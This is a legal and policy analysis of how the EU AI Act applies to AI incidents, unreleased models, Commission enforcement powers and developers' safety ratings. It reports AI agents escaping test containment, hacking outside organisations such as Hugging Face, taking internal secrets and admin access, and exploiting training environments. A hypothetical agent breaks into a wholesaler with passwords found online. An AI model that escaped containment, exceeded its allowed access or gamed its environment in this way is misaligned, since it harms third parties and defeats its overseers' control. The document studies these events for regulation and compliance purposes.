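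Press accounts disagree about whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that it had not. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says, citing Reuters, that a Commission spokesperson confirmed it had but would not say when. He also warned that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take. Euractiv dates a similarly worded warning to early September, so both accounts may be based on the same remarks.

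In mid-September, OpenAI disclosed more cases of misalignment and announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster. The Commission has also inquired about the companies' incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes this as the first test of how the Commission will enforce the rules.

### Did OpenAI have to report these events?

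Herbosch and a co-author concluded in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones might not be. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, the European policy think tank cep found no clear duty to report. It argues that the Act excludes testing before a model reaches the market, and that the affected model was unreleased.

The think tank's argument depends on whether the Act covers unreleased models. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part in the intrusion. If OpenAI already had that model on the EU market in July, the argument would not cover its share of the damage, even if the Act excludes unreleased models. Recital 115 also favours a broader duty, because it mentions a model's development as well as its use.

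Whether the harm was serious enough to report is a separate question. The Hugging Face breach clearly fits the Code's category for cyberattacks. The closest match on the Act's own list is serious harm to property, and the stolen code and the cost of securing the servers might qualify. OpenAI avoided having to argue the point by notifying the AI Office.

The case for a report on RubyGems is weaker. Nothing serious happened if OpenAI's description is right, and if the researchers are right but the attempt failed, it was a near miss. Euractiv presents the missing report as a failure to comply, but acknowledges that the Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be to require a report, and suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty fairly narrowly.

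The Next Web similarly said that the wiki incident doesn't fit cleanly into any of the Code's categories. The agents interfered with somebody else's website, but it is hard to call 18,000 posts on an abandoned wiki serious harm to property.

The EU's duty still appears broader than its American counterparts. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which all define a reportable incident the same way. Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer to subvert the developer's controls. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit it and show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the Hugging Face breach arguably did not qualify. GovAI reports that Californian officials also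 considered the breach below their state's threshold.

### Near misses and the incentive to classify downward

The Code defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A company must include data on near misses in its report on a serious incident if they seem connected to that incident, but it doesn't have to report them on their own. If the hypothetical developer's agents tried to break into 40 companies in a year and failed every time, the developer might not have to file any incident reports that year.

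Industries such as aviation collect many reports of this kind, partly by making it safe to submit them. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) report that the US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, including pilots and air traffic controllers. They distinguish systems meant for learning from systems meant to hold companies accountable. Few systems do both well, because people are reluctant to voluntarily report their mistakes to an authority that may fine them. They suggest that governments may need a separate system for each purpose.

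The AI Office is supposed to learn from incident reports, but it is part of the Commission, which can fine the companies that send them. A company therefore has a reason to put a doubtful event in a milder category. It can call the harm minor, or describe the event as misalignment and leave it to researchers. A company may do this in good faith. The Next Web considered OpenAI's distinction between the wiki and the Hugging Face breach a real one, since only the breach had security consequences for another company. But the company chooses the category itself and benefits from choosing a milder one. Fischer and Presta (2026) made the broader point in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report after such incidents.

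Under the Code, reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". The law firm act legal compares this to the EU's data protection law, under which notifying a data breach does not automatically lead to a penalty, but it doubts whether the principle will hold in practice. That doubt is reasonable because a final report has to explain which safeguards failed, and the Commission can still ask whether those safeguards met the company's other duties.

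However, the Commission can fine a company for failing to report a serious incident, and outsiders may discover the event anyway, as the researchers did with RubyGems. The company then has to explain both the event and why it did not report it. In a borderline case, it seems safer for a company to report early, with several unknowns, than to decide confidently that it doesn't have to report.

Arnold and Llerena argue that a law should not require a company to establish all the facts before reporting, because reports are meant to bring out the facts. The Code partly solves this problem by requiring a signatory to report if it reasonably suspects that its model caused a serious harm, but the text does not extend the same standard to a suspicion that the harm was serious.

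They also propose basing reporting on how much an event would change the authorities' understanding of the risks, and letting companies combine and anonymise some reports. This would suit near misses. The hypothetical developer could send the AI Office a quarterly summary of its 40 failed break-ins without naming customers, and file five-day reports only for attacks that succeeded.

Until such a system exists, a company can at least make it harder to downgrade an event internally. It could require people from two teams, such as security and alignment, to agree and write down their reasons before it classifies an event as not serious. The AI Office could later ask for those records and see the doubtful cases as well as the ones the company chose to report.

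## Do the duties cover models that have not been released?

The Act's duties apply to a model once its provider places it on the EU market, but a model can do harm before then, while the company is training it, testing it or letting only its own staff use it. The dispute over whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach reflects this mismatch.

Companies often use a model internally for months before they release it. Pistillo (2026) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a chapter of a legal commentary, that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. He also cites a METR estimate that the best models inside companies are about two months ahead of the best public ones. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model used for AI research could put vulnerabilities into code or corrupt the training data of its successors.

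Training can make a model dangerous before its release. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI found its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. A compliance team therefore needs to know whether its duties begin when colleagues get access to a model or when customers do, but the Act is unclear on this.

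### The case for leaving unreleased models out

Under Article 2, the Act covers companies that place AI systems on the market or "put them into service", which includes a company's own use. For general-purpose models, Article 2 mentions only placing on the market. Article 3 defines that as supplying a model for the first time for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. A model that never leaves the company doesn't obviously fit this definition.

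Three provisions also exclude research or development:

- **Article 2(6)** exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development.
- **Article 2(8)** exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before the company places it on the market or puts it into service.
- **Article 3(63)**, which defines a general-purpose model, leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

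In Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), legal commentator Zhang Ying reads the definitions of a model, a provider and placing on the market together, and concludes that the duties to document models, test them and report incidents all presuppose a release. Zhang considers this a structural gap in a law written for finished models.

California's SB 53 expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their frontier models, but the AI Act has no such explicit requirement.

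### The case for including them

Article 55 requires providers to assess the risks of developing a model as well as those of selling or using it. Recital 115 refers to incidents caused by a model's development. Signatories of the Code promise to assess risks throughout a model's lifecycle, including development before release, and to continue developing or using a model only if they find its risks acceptable. A company may have to notify the Commission about a model before training it.

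These texts show that the duties also cover development when a company has put a model on the market or is preparing to do so. They are weaker evidence that the duties cover a model the company never intends to release. Pistillo also treats these as separate questions.

The Commission's guidelines include a model "used for internal processes" among their examples of placing a model on the market. But under Recital 97, the duties do not apply to a company's own model if its use is purely internal, is not essential for providing a product or service to others, and does not affect people's rights.

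A model that summarises staff meetings would normally be exempt, while one that decides which customers get refunds would probably not be. A model that writes the code for the company's next product is harder to classify, because the company could build the product without it, but perhaps not in the same year.

### From internal use to the market

Pistillo's main argument for covering internal use has four steps:

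1. To make an unreleased model useful to its staff, a company usually connects it to tools, data and an interface. The model is then part of an AI system.
2. The Act covers companies that put a system into service, and Article 3(11) includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union".
3. Under Recital 97, if a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
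4. The duties for models therefore apply once the company puts the system into service for its own use in the EU, even if no customer ever sees the model.

He then interprets the exclusions narrowly. Article 2(8) exempts only work done before anyone puts the model to use. Article 2(6) exempts only models built and used solely for science, and Recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately.

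Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's law on chemicals, to separate scientific research from product research. Under REACH, scientific research happens in controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research can extend to full-scale production. By analogy, a model that researchers train to deceive so that they can study deception in a controlled setting would be exempt, but a model that helps train the company's next commercial model would not.

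Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy has limits. The particle accelerator at CERN is enormous but still used for scientific research. The EU's data protection law also defines scientific research broadly, including technological development and privately funded work, and a developer would prefer that definition.

The argument is strongest at the third step, because Recital 97 describes almost exactly this situation. The argument also avoids the odd result that the Act could cover an internal tool built on a weak, specialised model but not the same tool built on the company's most capable model.

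Pistillo's argument is weaker where it relies on recitals, which help to interpret the articles but cannot override them. Pistillo rejects a broad reading of Recital 109 because it would conflict with Article 2(6). An opponent could treat Recital 97 the same way, since Article 2 never mentions putting a *model* into service. Pistillo can reply that "placing on the market" is vague enough for a recital to clarify, but that reply would succeed only if a court agreed.

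Geography is a bigger problem, because the second step depends on use "in the Union" and Pistillo concedes that it is unclear how courts will interpret those words. If only staff in California use the system, the argument may fail. The Act covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU, but that rule concerns systems, and such use probably doesn't count as placing the underlying model on the market.

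Pistillo also considers a simpler route, interpreting "placing on the market" broadly enough to include a company supplying itself, but finds it less persuasive. The idea has some precedent, since an EU law on deforestation treats using goods in one's own business as commercial activity. But it would leave little difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

### The two models in the Hugging Face case

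OpenAI already offered one of the models in the breach, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the public. OpenAI said the other, an "internal-only research model", "had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, quotes this finding and warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house.

If OpenAI's offer of Sol included the EU, both readings cover that model. Article 2(8) exempts tests of a model only before that model reaches the market. OpenAI could argue that the version it tested differed from the one its customers used. That argument would be weak if only the safeguards differed, because the Code treats such versions as the same model.

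The research model falls outside the Act if only released models count. Under Pistillo's reading, Article 2(8) would still exempt the model if it ran only in tests, but the duties would probably apply if engineers in a European office also used it to write code. His argument is therefore least useful to the Commission for incidents during testing, which are the ones it is now investigating.

The research model's origin might matter more than its use. The Commission treats models built from the same pretraining run as one model. If OpenAI built the research model from the same run as a product on sale in the EU, the Commission could argue that it was an unreleased version of a model already on the market. OpenAI would probably object that Article 3(63) exempts research versions too.

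Outsiders do not know how OpenAI built the research model. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose whether an internal model belongs to the same family as a released one, or is a fine-tuned or distilled variant of it. The AI Office could sensibly ask OpenAI for this information early on.

### The dispute among lawyers

In October 2026, Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises the legal disagreement in that report.

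Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service if the agent escapes during testing.

An unnamed Commission official partly agreed, telling Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates globally, and the breach affected customers in the EU.

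The official's position makes sense as policy, since a company should not avoid responsibility for an attack by saying that the agents behind it were being tested. But it has less support in the Act's text, which requires someone to *supply* a model in the course of a commercial activity. OpenAI's agents harmed Hugging Face, which does business in the EU, but OpenAI did not supply the agents to it.

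The theory would also make the duties depend on luck. Suppose two developers run the same test with the same weak barriers. One developer's agents escape and attack a firm in Lyon, while the other's never try to escape. On the official's account, the Act applies only to the first developer, although both took the same risk. If the agents had attacked a firm with no business in Europe, the Act might apply to neither.

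### Could the incidents count as failures of risk assessment?

The Commission could avoid most of this dispute by focusing on the models that OpenAI and Anthropic already had on the market. Officials could ask whether the companies had adequately assessed and reduced those models' systemic risks, without deciding whether an escaped agent had entered the market.

The Commission could ask whether OpenAI had assessed what might happen if GPT-5.6 Sol worked as an agent behind unreliable barriers, and then why OpenAI resumed testing in July after three warnings. The research exemption gives OpenAI little help with these questions because the Act covers the model.

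The Commission could also address the research model indirectly, through the cybersecurity duty in Article 55. According to Constantin, the agents read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI and gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure. If the attack exposed the parameters of a released model, the Commission could rely on that duty whether or not the attacker was itself on the market.

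The requests the Commission has sent fit this approach. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that they cover security, including whether developers run models in environments that the models cannot break out of. They also cover external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. A provider can answer all of these requests about its released models.

This approach may also help with a problem of timing. The incidents happened in July 2026, just before the Commission gained its power to impose fines, and a company could dispute whether the Commission can fine it for earlier conduct. If the company's risk assessment was still inadequate in September, the Commission could rely on that instead.

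The approach would not cover a start-up training its first model, because that company has nothing on the market yet. It would also be hard to apply to a research model that had its own pretraining run and separate infrastructure. The Commission would have to show that the assessment was inadequate, since even a good assessment can miss something.

### What each reading means for a compliance team

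The hypothetical developer from earlier sections has five projects. The table shows which internal processes each would enter if the company followed each reading:

| Project | Only released models count | Internal use counts too |
|---|---|---|
| New tests of a model already on sale in the EU | Compute ledger, Framework and incident process | The same |
| A model in training for release in June | Ledger and Framework now, with incident reports probably due only after release | Incident reports due once EU staff use the model |
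| An unreleased coding assistant for staff in Dublin | Ledger only | All three |
| The same assistant for staff in California only | Ledger only | Ledger, and possibly the other two |
| A small model trained to deceive, for a safety experiment | Ledger only | Ledger only |

Every project belongs in the ledger because an unreleased model can affect the compute total of a released one, for example by generating private training data for it. The company may also later release a model that began as an experiment.

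The choice of reading affects deadlines most. In the earlier calendar, the developer tests its model from 10 May to 4 June 2027 and releases it on 22 June. Suppose it also gives its engineers in Dublin an early version to use as a coding assistant on 3 May. If that counts as placing the model on the market, the Model Report is due seven weeks earlier, before the main evaluation starts.

The developer could test the model before giving it to staff, which would improve safety but delay its engineers. It could also let the engineers in California use the model and block those in Dublin. The second option would take little effort and might be lawful, but it would not make the model safer. If the Act's duties depended on which office uses a model, developers would probably often block their EU offices instead of testing first.

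For incidents, the developer should treat unreleased models like released ones until it has established the facts. Agents from two models may share the same test environment, as they did at OpenAI, and the team could easily spend its five days working out which model caused the damage. The developer can preserve the logs, assign an investigator and then let a lawyer decide whether to file. If it files without believing it has to, it can say so in the report.

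An incident before release can also affect what the developer has to disclose later. If the June model escapes from a test in April, the developer may not have to report the escape under the narrower reading. But it has to explain in its Model Report why the risks are acceptable, and leaving out the escape would mislead the AI Office.

In a signatory's Model Report on a released model, the development plans must cover any use of other AI models to improve it. An unreleased research model could therefore appear in that report even if it needs no report of its own.

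### Which decision would settle the question?

*EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that the Commission may open formal proceedings against the two companies in December 2026 or January 2027. Opening a case would not settle what the Act means, and a final decision might not either. For example, if the Commission fined OpenAI for a poor risk assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, a court could uphold the fine without discussing the research model.

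The EU courts could settle the question only if a provider challenged a decision that it had breached Article 55 over a model it had never released. The Court of Justice would then have to decide whether an internally used model can count as placed on the market under Recital 97, despite the exclusion in Article 3(63). It would also have to decide what "in the Union" means for a company whose researchers work in California but share their results with Europe. For models that a company has only tested, the Court would have to rule on the Commission's theory about escapes.

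The Commission could clarify its position sooner by revising its guidelines, although the courts could disagree. The subject is at least on its agenda. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 16 November the AI Office briefed the Act's Advisory Forum on incidents and the automation of AI research.

If the Court rejected the broader reading, the EU would have to amend the Act to cover models that stay inside a company. According to Huxiu, developing a model can already trigger Illinois's AI safety law. But Zhang notes that the main disclosure duties in the American state laws still depend on deployment.

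## How does the AI Office check, and how do companies prepare to answer?

The Commission alone supervises and enforces the rules for general-purpose models, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) explains, while national authorities handle much of the supervision and enforcement for AI systems. Articles 88 to 94 of the Act give the Commission its powers, Article 101 lets it impose fines, and a July 2026 regulation sets out the procedure.

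### From conversation to fines

Supervision normally starts with a technical compliance dialogue, in which officials discuss with a developer's staff how the company assesses and reduces its risks. The European Commission planned to "continue and, if anything, intensify" these talks after it gained its enforcement powers. If talking is not enough, it has four stronger tools:

| Tool | What the Commission can do | What it usually needs first |
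|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers by a deadline | A stated purpose |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model or appoint experts to test it | Too little information from requests, or an alert from the Scientific Panel |
| Request for measures (Article 93) | Require the company to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Signs of a breach or a serious systemic risk |
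| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Preliminary findings that the company has had a chance to answer |

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum fine of 1% for companies that ignore a request or refuse access to a model. This appears to be a mistake, because the European Commission can apply the usual 3% maximum to unanswered requests too.

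Accounts also differ on what happens when a company doesn't answer. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that refusing one request is enough to be fined. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission would send a second request and could fine the company if it ignored that too. The difference may come from competition law, under which a company can decline a "simple request" without being fined, and only a formal decision compels it to answer. The AI Office also called its first requests "simple requests". But Article 101 of the AI Act does not mention a second request, so a company would be unwise to wait for one.

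An evaluation can give officials much more access than a request. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), they may ask for a model's source code, its parameters, the infrastructure it runs on, and every level of access the company gives its own employees. They may set a minimum speed, so a company can't comply by offering a connection too slow for serious testing. They may also require the company to stop logging what they do, because the logs could show it which weaknesses the testers were looking for and allow it to fix only those.

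Security teams won't like the rule about logs, because to catch thieves they monitor who accesses a model's parameters. While the rules were in draft, the technology industry association CCIA Europe (2026) asked for stronger safeguards for models' integrity and security. The final text allows the demand only to the extent necessary for the evaluation. A developer could perhaps offer to record that an official connected but not what the official typed.

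The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests, and may choose members of the Scientific Panel directly. It must consider any contracts an expert has had with a model provider over at least the previous 12 months, but the rules don't set an amount that disqualifies an expert. The company can object to an expert but can't veto the appointment.

If a developer offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case without an order or a fine. The hypothetical developer from earlier sections, whose agent broke into a Belgian wholesaler's ordering system, might promise to stop its agents from using passwords they find online. If it later broke that promise, the Commission could reopen the case.

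The Commission can order interim measures before it opens a case, including keeping a model off the market. It can do this only when there is an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

### What a formal case involves

The Commission must send a company preliminary findings before it can fine the company. The company then has at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages, not counting annexes that contain only evidence. The deadline is likely to be a bigger problem than the page limit, which allows nearly 40,000 words at the maximum of 4,700 characters a page.

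The company can see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets the documents the findings mention, with other parties' business secrets removed. Normally, only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the company has named to the Commission may read the whole file unredacted, and they may not pass on what they learn. The engineers who know the model best may therefore never see all the evidence about it. A developer that expects a case should find outside experts early, because three weeks is little time for them to learn how its models work.

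The Commission has five years after the conduct ends to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts the five years, up to ten in total, not counting time in court. If the conduct ended in July 2026 and the Commission sent a request in October, the period would run until October 2031, and further steps could extend it to July 2036. The Code's five-year minimum for keeping incident records may therefore be too short for a company that wants to defend itself.

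### The record from August to December 2026

The procedural rules entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, and the first formal requests followed on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed the requests to Euractiv that week. She wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. She did not name the recipients, but said some providers had not received a request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. The lack of a request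 therefore does not necessarily mean that a company's models are less risky.

The Office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It chose companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

Some headlines did not clearly distinguish these two efforts. In *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, Borak (2026) counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) linked the summer's incidents to requests sent to dozens of companies. According to Euractiv, most of these companies probably faced questions about copyright, and only some developers of the most advanced models had to explain their security.

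Euronews reported the investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. By then, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's summary of the report.

The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirmed the two requests on 25 November. The companies had to list every time a model had breached containment and state whether this had affected the EU. They also had to explain what they had changed in their risk assessment and safety and security practices. The Commission did not comment there on the documents the companies had volunteered.

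Bloomberg cited unnamed sources when it reported in early December that formal investigations were in preparation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that a spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies". By then, the "investigation" that newspapers had described in October still consisted of requests and replies, and the Commission had not announced any proceedings, formal evaluation of a model or fine under these rules.

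If the Commission opens a case, a fine may take a long time. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's duties applying to the largest platforms, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. None of these early cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that they changed how seriously platforms took the law.

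The Commission is under pressure both to enforce the rules firmly and to hold back. SaferAI, a non-profit, had joined an open letter calling for firm enforcement. Its Chloé Touzet told Soares (2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*) that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". After the EU announced a fine of €890 million for Google under a different law, US President Donald Trump threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price".

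### How a company answers a request

The law firm Wilson Sonsini advised developers to decide in advance who is responsible for a request, when to involve senior staff, and who checks the legal position and the facts. To see why, suppose the AI Office writes to the hypothetical developer on Monday 22 November 2027 about the break-in at the wholesaler. It asks when the company learned of its model's involvement, whether any earlier test had shown similar behaviour, and what the company has changed since. The answers are due on 13 December.

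One person should be accountable for the reply. She gives each question to someone who knows the facts, tracks what is missing, and approves everything sent to the Office. Without her, a policy officer might tell officials one thing in a meeting while the security team wrote another. She also decides whether to ask for more time. The company must make that request before the deadline and give reasons.

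The wholesaler's complaint named the model on 4 October but was misfiled. The incident file shows that a security engineer identified the model's role on 7 October. A reply with only the later date would leave out what the company had already been told. To answer the question about dates, the accountable person therefore needs a timeline of who received which information and what they did with it. The reply should give both dates and explain the misfiling.

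To answer the question about earlier tests, she has to look beyond the compliance files. Suppose that in August a researcher mentioned in a team chat that, during a test, the model had used a password it found. The developer left this out of the updated Model Report that its executives approved on 17 September. If the developer now tells the Office that it had seen no such behaviour, the answer will be false. If it discloses the message, the Office will ask why the report omitted it. That conversation will be unpleasant, but the company can correct the report and explain how it missed the message.

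The Commission may also find out that an answer is false. It reserves the right to interview a company's staff during an investigation, according to McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*. The researcher could also report the omission herself. Before sending the reply, the company should check it against the Model Report, the incident reports and anything it has told authorities in California, because officials may eventually compare them.

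### Lawyers' letters and trade secrets

Legal privilege, the right to keep legal advice confidential, may protect American developers less in the EU than at home. In the United States, it can cover advice from a company's own lawyers. In EU competition cases, the courts protect correspondence with independent lawyers qualified in Europe but not with in-house lawyers. The AI Act's procedural rules do not mention privilege, so a developer cannot be sure that it could withhold an in-house lawyer's analysis of an incident.

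The sensible response is to have engineers write a factual account of what the model did, which the company expects to hand over, and have outside lawyers write separate advice on what it means legally. Copying a lawyer into every technical discussion would be worse, because it might not protect the messages from disclosure, and staff who treat ordinary test results as legally sensitive may stop sharing them with colleagues who need them.

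Developers also need to be precise about trade secrets. Telling the Commission a secret does not make it public, but documents can later enter a case file. The Commission may ask a company to mark each confidential passage, justify each claim and supply a version with the secrets removed. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. A developer that marks all 300 pages of a reply as confidential therefore risks losing protection for the ten pages that need it. If the Commission rejects a claim, the company has one week to object to disclosure.

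Sending the reply also takes preparation. Documents need a qualified electronic signature, which has a special legal status in the EU, and they count as received only on the day the Commission acknowledges them. If the Commission can't open a file or verify its signature, it treats the document as not received, though the company gets a chance to fix the problem. The accountable person would be wise to test the process well before the deadline.

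A request for model access would need different people, because the developer's engineers would have to give officials a working version of the model, perhaps without its safeguards, over a secure connection that does not record the officials' activity. A company that already gives outside evaluators deep access could adapt that arrangement, while others might have to build one by the Commission's deadline.

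### Who does the checking?

The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported in July that the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people. Other figures are similar. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff, with 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Virkkunen told the European Parliament in June that the safety unit had more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

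McNeil described the Office as expanding by 38 people when enforcement began. Soares clarifies that these posts were only proposed and depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all 38 people joined the safety and compliance teams, the two teams would have about 110 people. Christoph notes that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Five members of the European Parliament warned in May that the Office's resources did not match its tasks.

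Touzet proposes that the AI Office concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That seems right, since 36 people can follow five or six developers closely but not thirty. Pursuing dozens of companies over missing copyright documents also takes some of the office's time, though perhaps not that of the same specialists.

The Scientific Panel adds expertise that the Office would struggle to hire. According to the European Commission, most of the panel's 60 members work in academia, and their fields include model evaluation, cyberattacks and the measurement of compute. They serve for two years. Two members, Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, helped lead the drafting of the Code's safety and security chapter. The panel contributed questions to the October requests.

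Panel members advise the Office but do not replace its staff. At their meeting on 23 November, they were still working out the scope of their first projects, on evaluations and on the main systemic risks. Some members have ties to the field they would judge. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models for frontier developers. The Commission would have to weigh such contracts before appointing a member to evaluate a model, and the best-qualified people might be the hardest to appoint.

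The Office also depends on outsiders for information that companies leave out. The European Commission opened three channels when enforcement began:

- **The Whistleblower Tool** is for people who work with providers of models or AI systems.
- **A channel for downstream providers** lets firms that build on a model report its developer.
- **The Complaint Tool** is open to anyone but covers AI systems that the Office supervises, such as a developer's own chatbot.

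The public has no channel designed for reporting evidence about a model itself. The Whistleblower Tool is probably the most valuable of the three for judging risk, because only an insider is likely to know about a worrying test missing from the Model Report. The Commission promises to treat reports confidentially but does not appear to have published how many it has received.

### Can the Office judge a risk assessment?

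A small office can easily check whether a Model Report has arrived and contains every required part. Deciding whether the report's conclusions are right is much harder, and there is some evidence that the Office is not ready to do so.

The Next Web reported in July that the Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gained access to Mythos 5 three months after selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). The Commission can now compel access, so these delays may mostly reflect its weaker position before it had that power. It has not announced any use of the power.

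The Office is also still learning what good testing looks like. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on the Office's workshop about evaluators' qualifications and independence. On 27 November the Commission asked for advice on "embedded evaluations", in which outsiders work inside a company with access like an employee's. Its questions for a workshop in January 2027 include how long such evaluators should stay and who could grade them. Consulting experts on a new method is reasonable, but in the meantime officials will find it harder to tell a developer that its outside testing is below the state of the art.

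There is also evidence of real technical ability. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* that ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre are testing Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, alongside American and European systems. The October requests concerned what OpenAI and Anthropic had changed since the incidents, and officials need some understanding of containment and security to judge the answers. If the Office did find the companies' voluntary documents insufficient, that would suggest someone read them closely, although the documents may simply have been incomplete.

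The answer probably depends on the risk. If officials had access to the hypothetical developer's model, they could repeat the company's hacking test with better tools. If the model completed 25% of the tasks, above the company's own limit of 20%, they would have a strong argument even without an official threshold. The Office also has most of its technical staff in cybersecurity, where it can call on ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

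The biological test would be much harder to repeat, because the Office would have to recruit dozens of graduates, as well as experts to score their work. The Office could still check the statistics. Even an official with no biology training could see from the wide range of uncertainty that the study was too small, and ask for a larger one.

Officials would find the company's conclusion hardest to check if it rested on its experts' overall impression. They could ask who the experts were and what evidence they saw, and the panel might find other experts who disagreed. But officials could not recalculate the result, and they could overrule it only by defending one set of expert opinions against another.

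## Have developers' practices changed since the duties began?

Several groups rated AI companies' safety practices around the time the duties began on 2 August 2025, and some have rated them again since. Most companies' scores have stayed about the same or fallen. Public safety policies have become fuller and cover more risks, but the leading developers have weakened some of their older promises.

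The ratings are based mainly on what companies publish, but most of the documents required under the Code go to the AI Office. The latest rating also covers only the period up to 3 June 2026, two months before the Commission could fine anyone, so no rating measures what companies did once enforcement began.

### What did companies already do in 2025?

The non-profit SaferAI rated companies' safety policies in July 2025, about two weeks before the duties began. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) explains that SaferAI used 65 criteria, giving 0% for a practice the policy did not mention and 100% for an exemplary one. Anthropic scored highest, at 35%, according to MLex's *AI companies’ risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025). Meta scored 22%, up from 14% a year earlier.

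*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) presents SaferAI's ratings of 12 companies in more detail. The ratings give equal weight to how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs the work. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best policy on every criterion would have scored 54%.

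The study is close to a baseline, since Anthropic's policy dated from May 2025, though xAI's came out in August. The scores are low partly because the researchers took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They note that the criteria resemble parts of the Code but do not follow it, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company met 18% of the Code. The results still give a rough idea of which parts of the Code described existing habits and which asked for something new:

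| What the Code asks for | What the 12 policies contained |
|---|---|
| Assess four named risks | Most covered two to four areas of risk, and only Google DeepMind covered all four that the researchers looked for |
| Look for other risks | Every company scored 10% or less |
| Estimate how likely and severe each harm is | No company published such estimates for its risk scenarios |
| Set criteria for acceptable risk | Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate |
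| Have an executive monitor risk independently | The median score for a dedicated risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic described a similar post in detail |
| Provide assurance, for example through internal audit | Seven companies scored 0% on internal audit |

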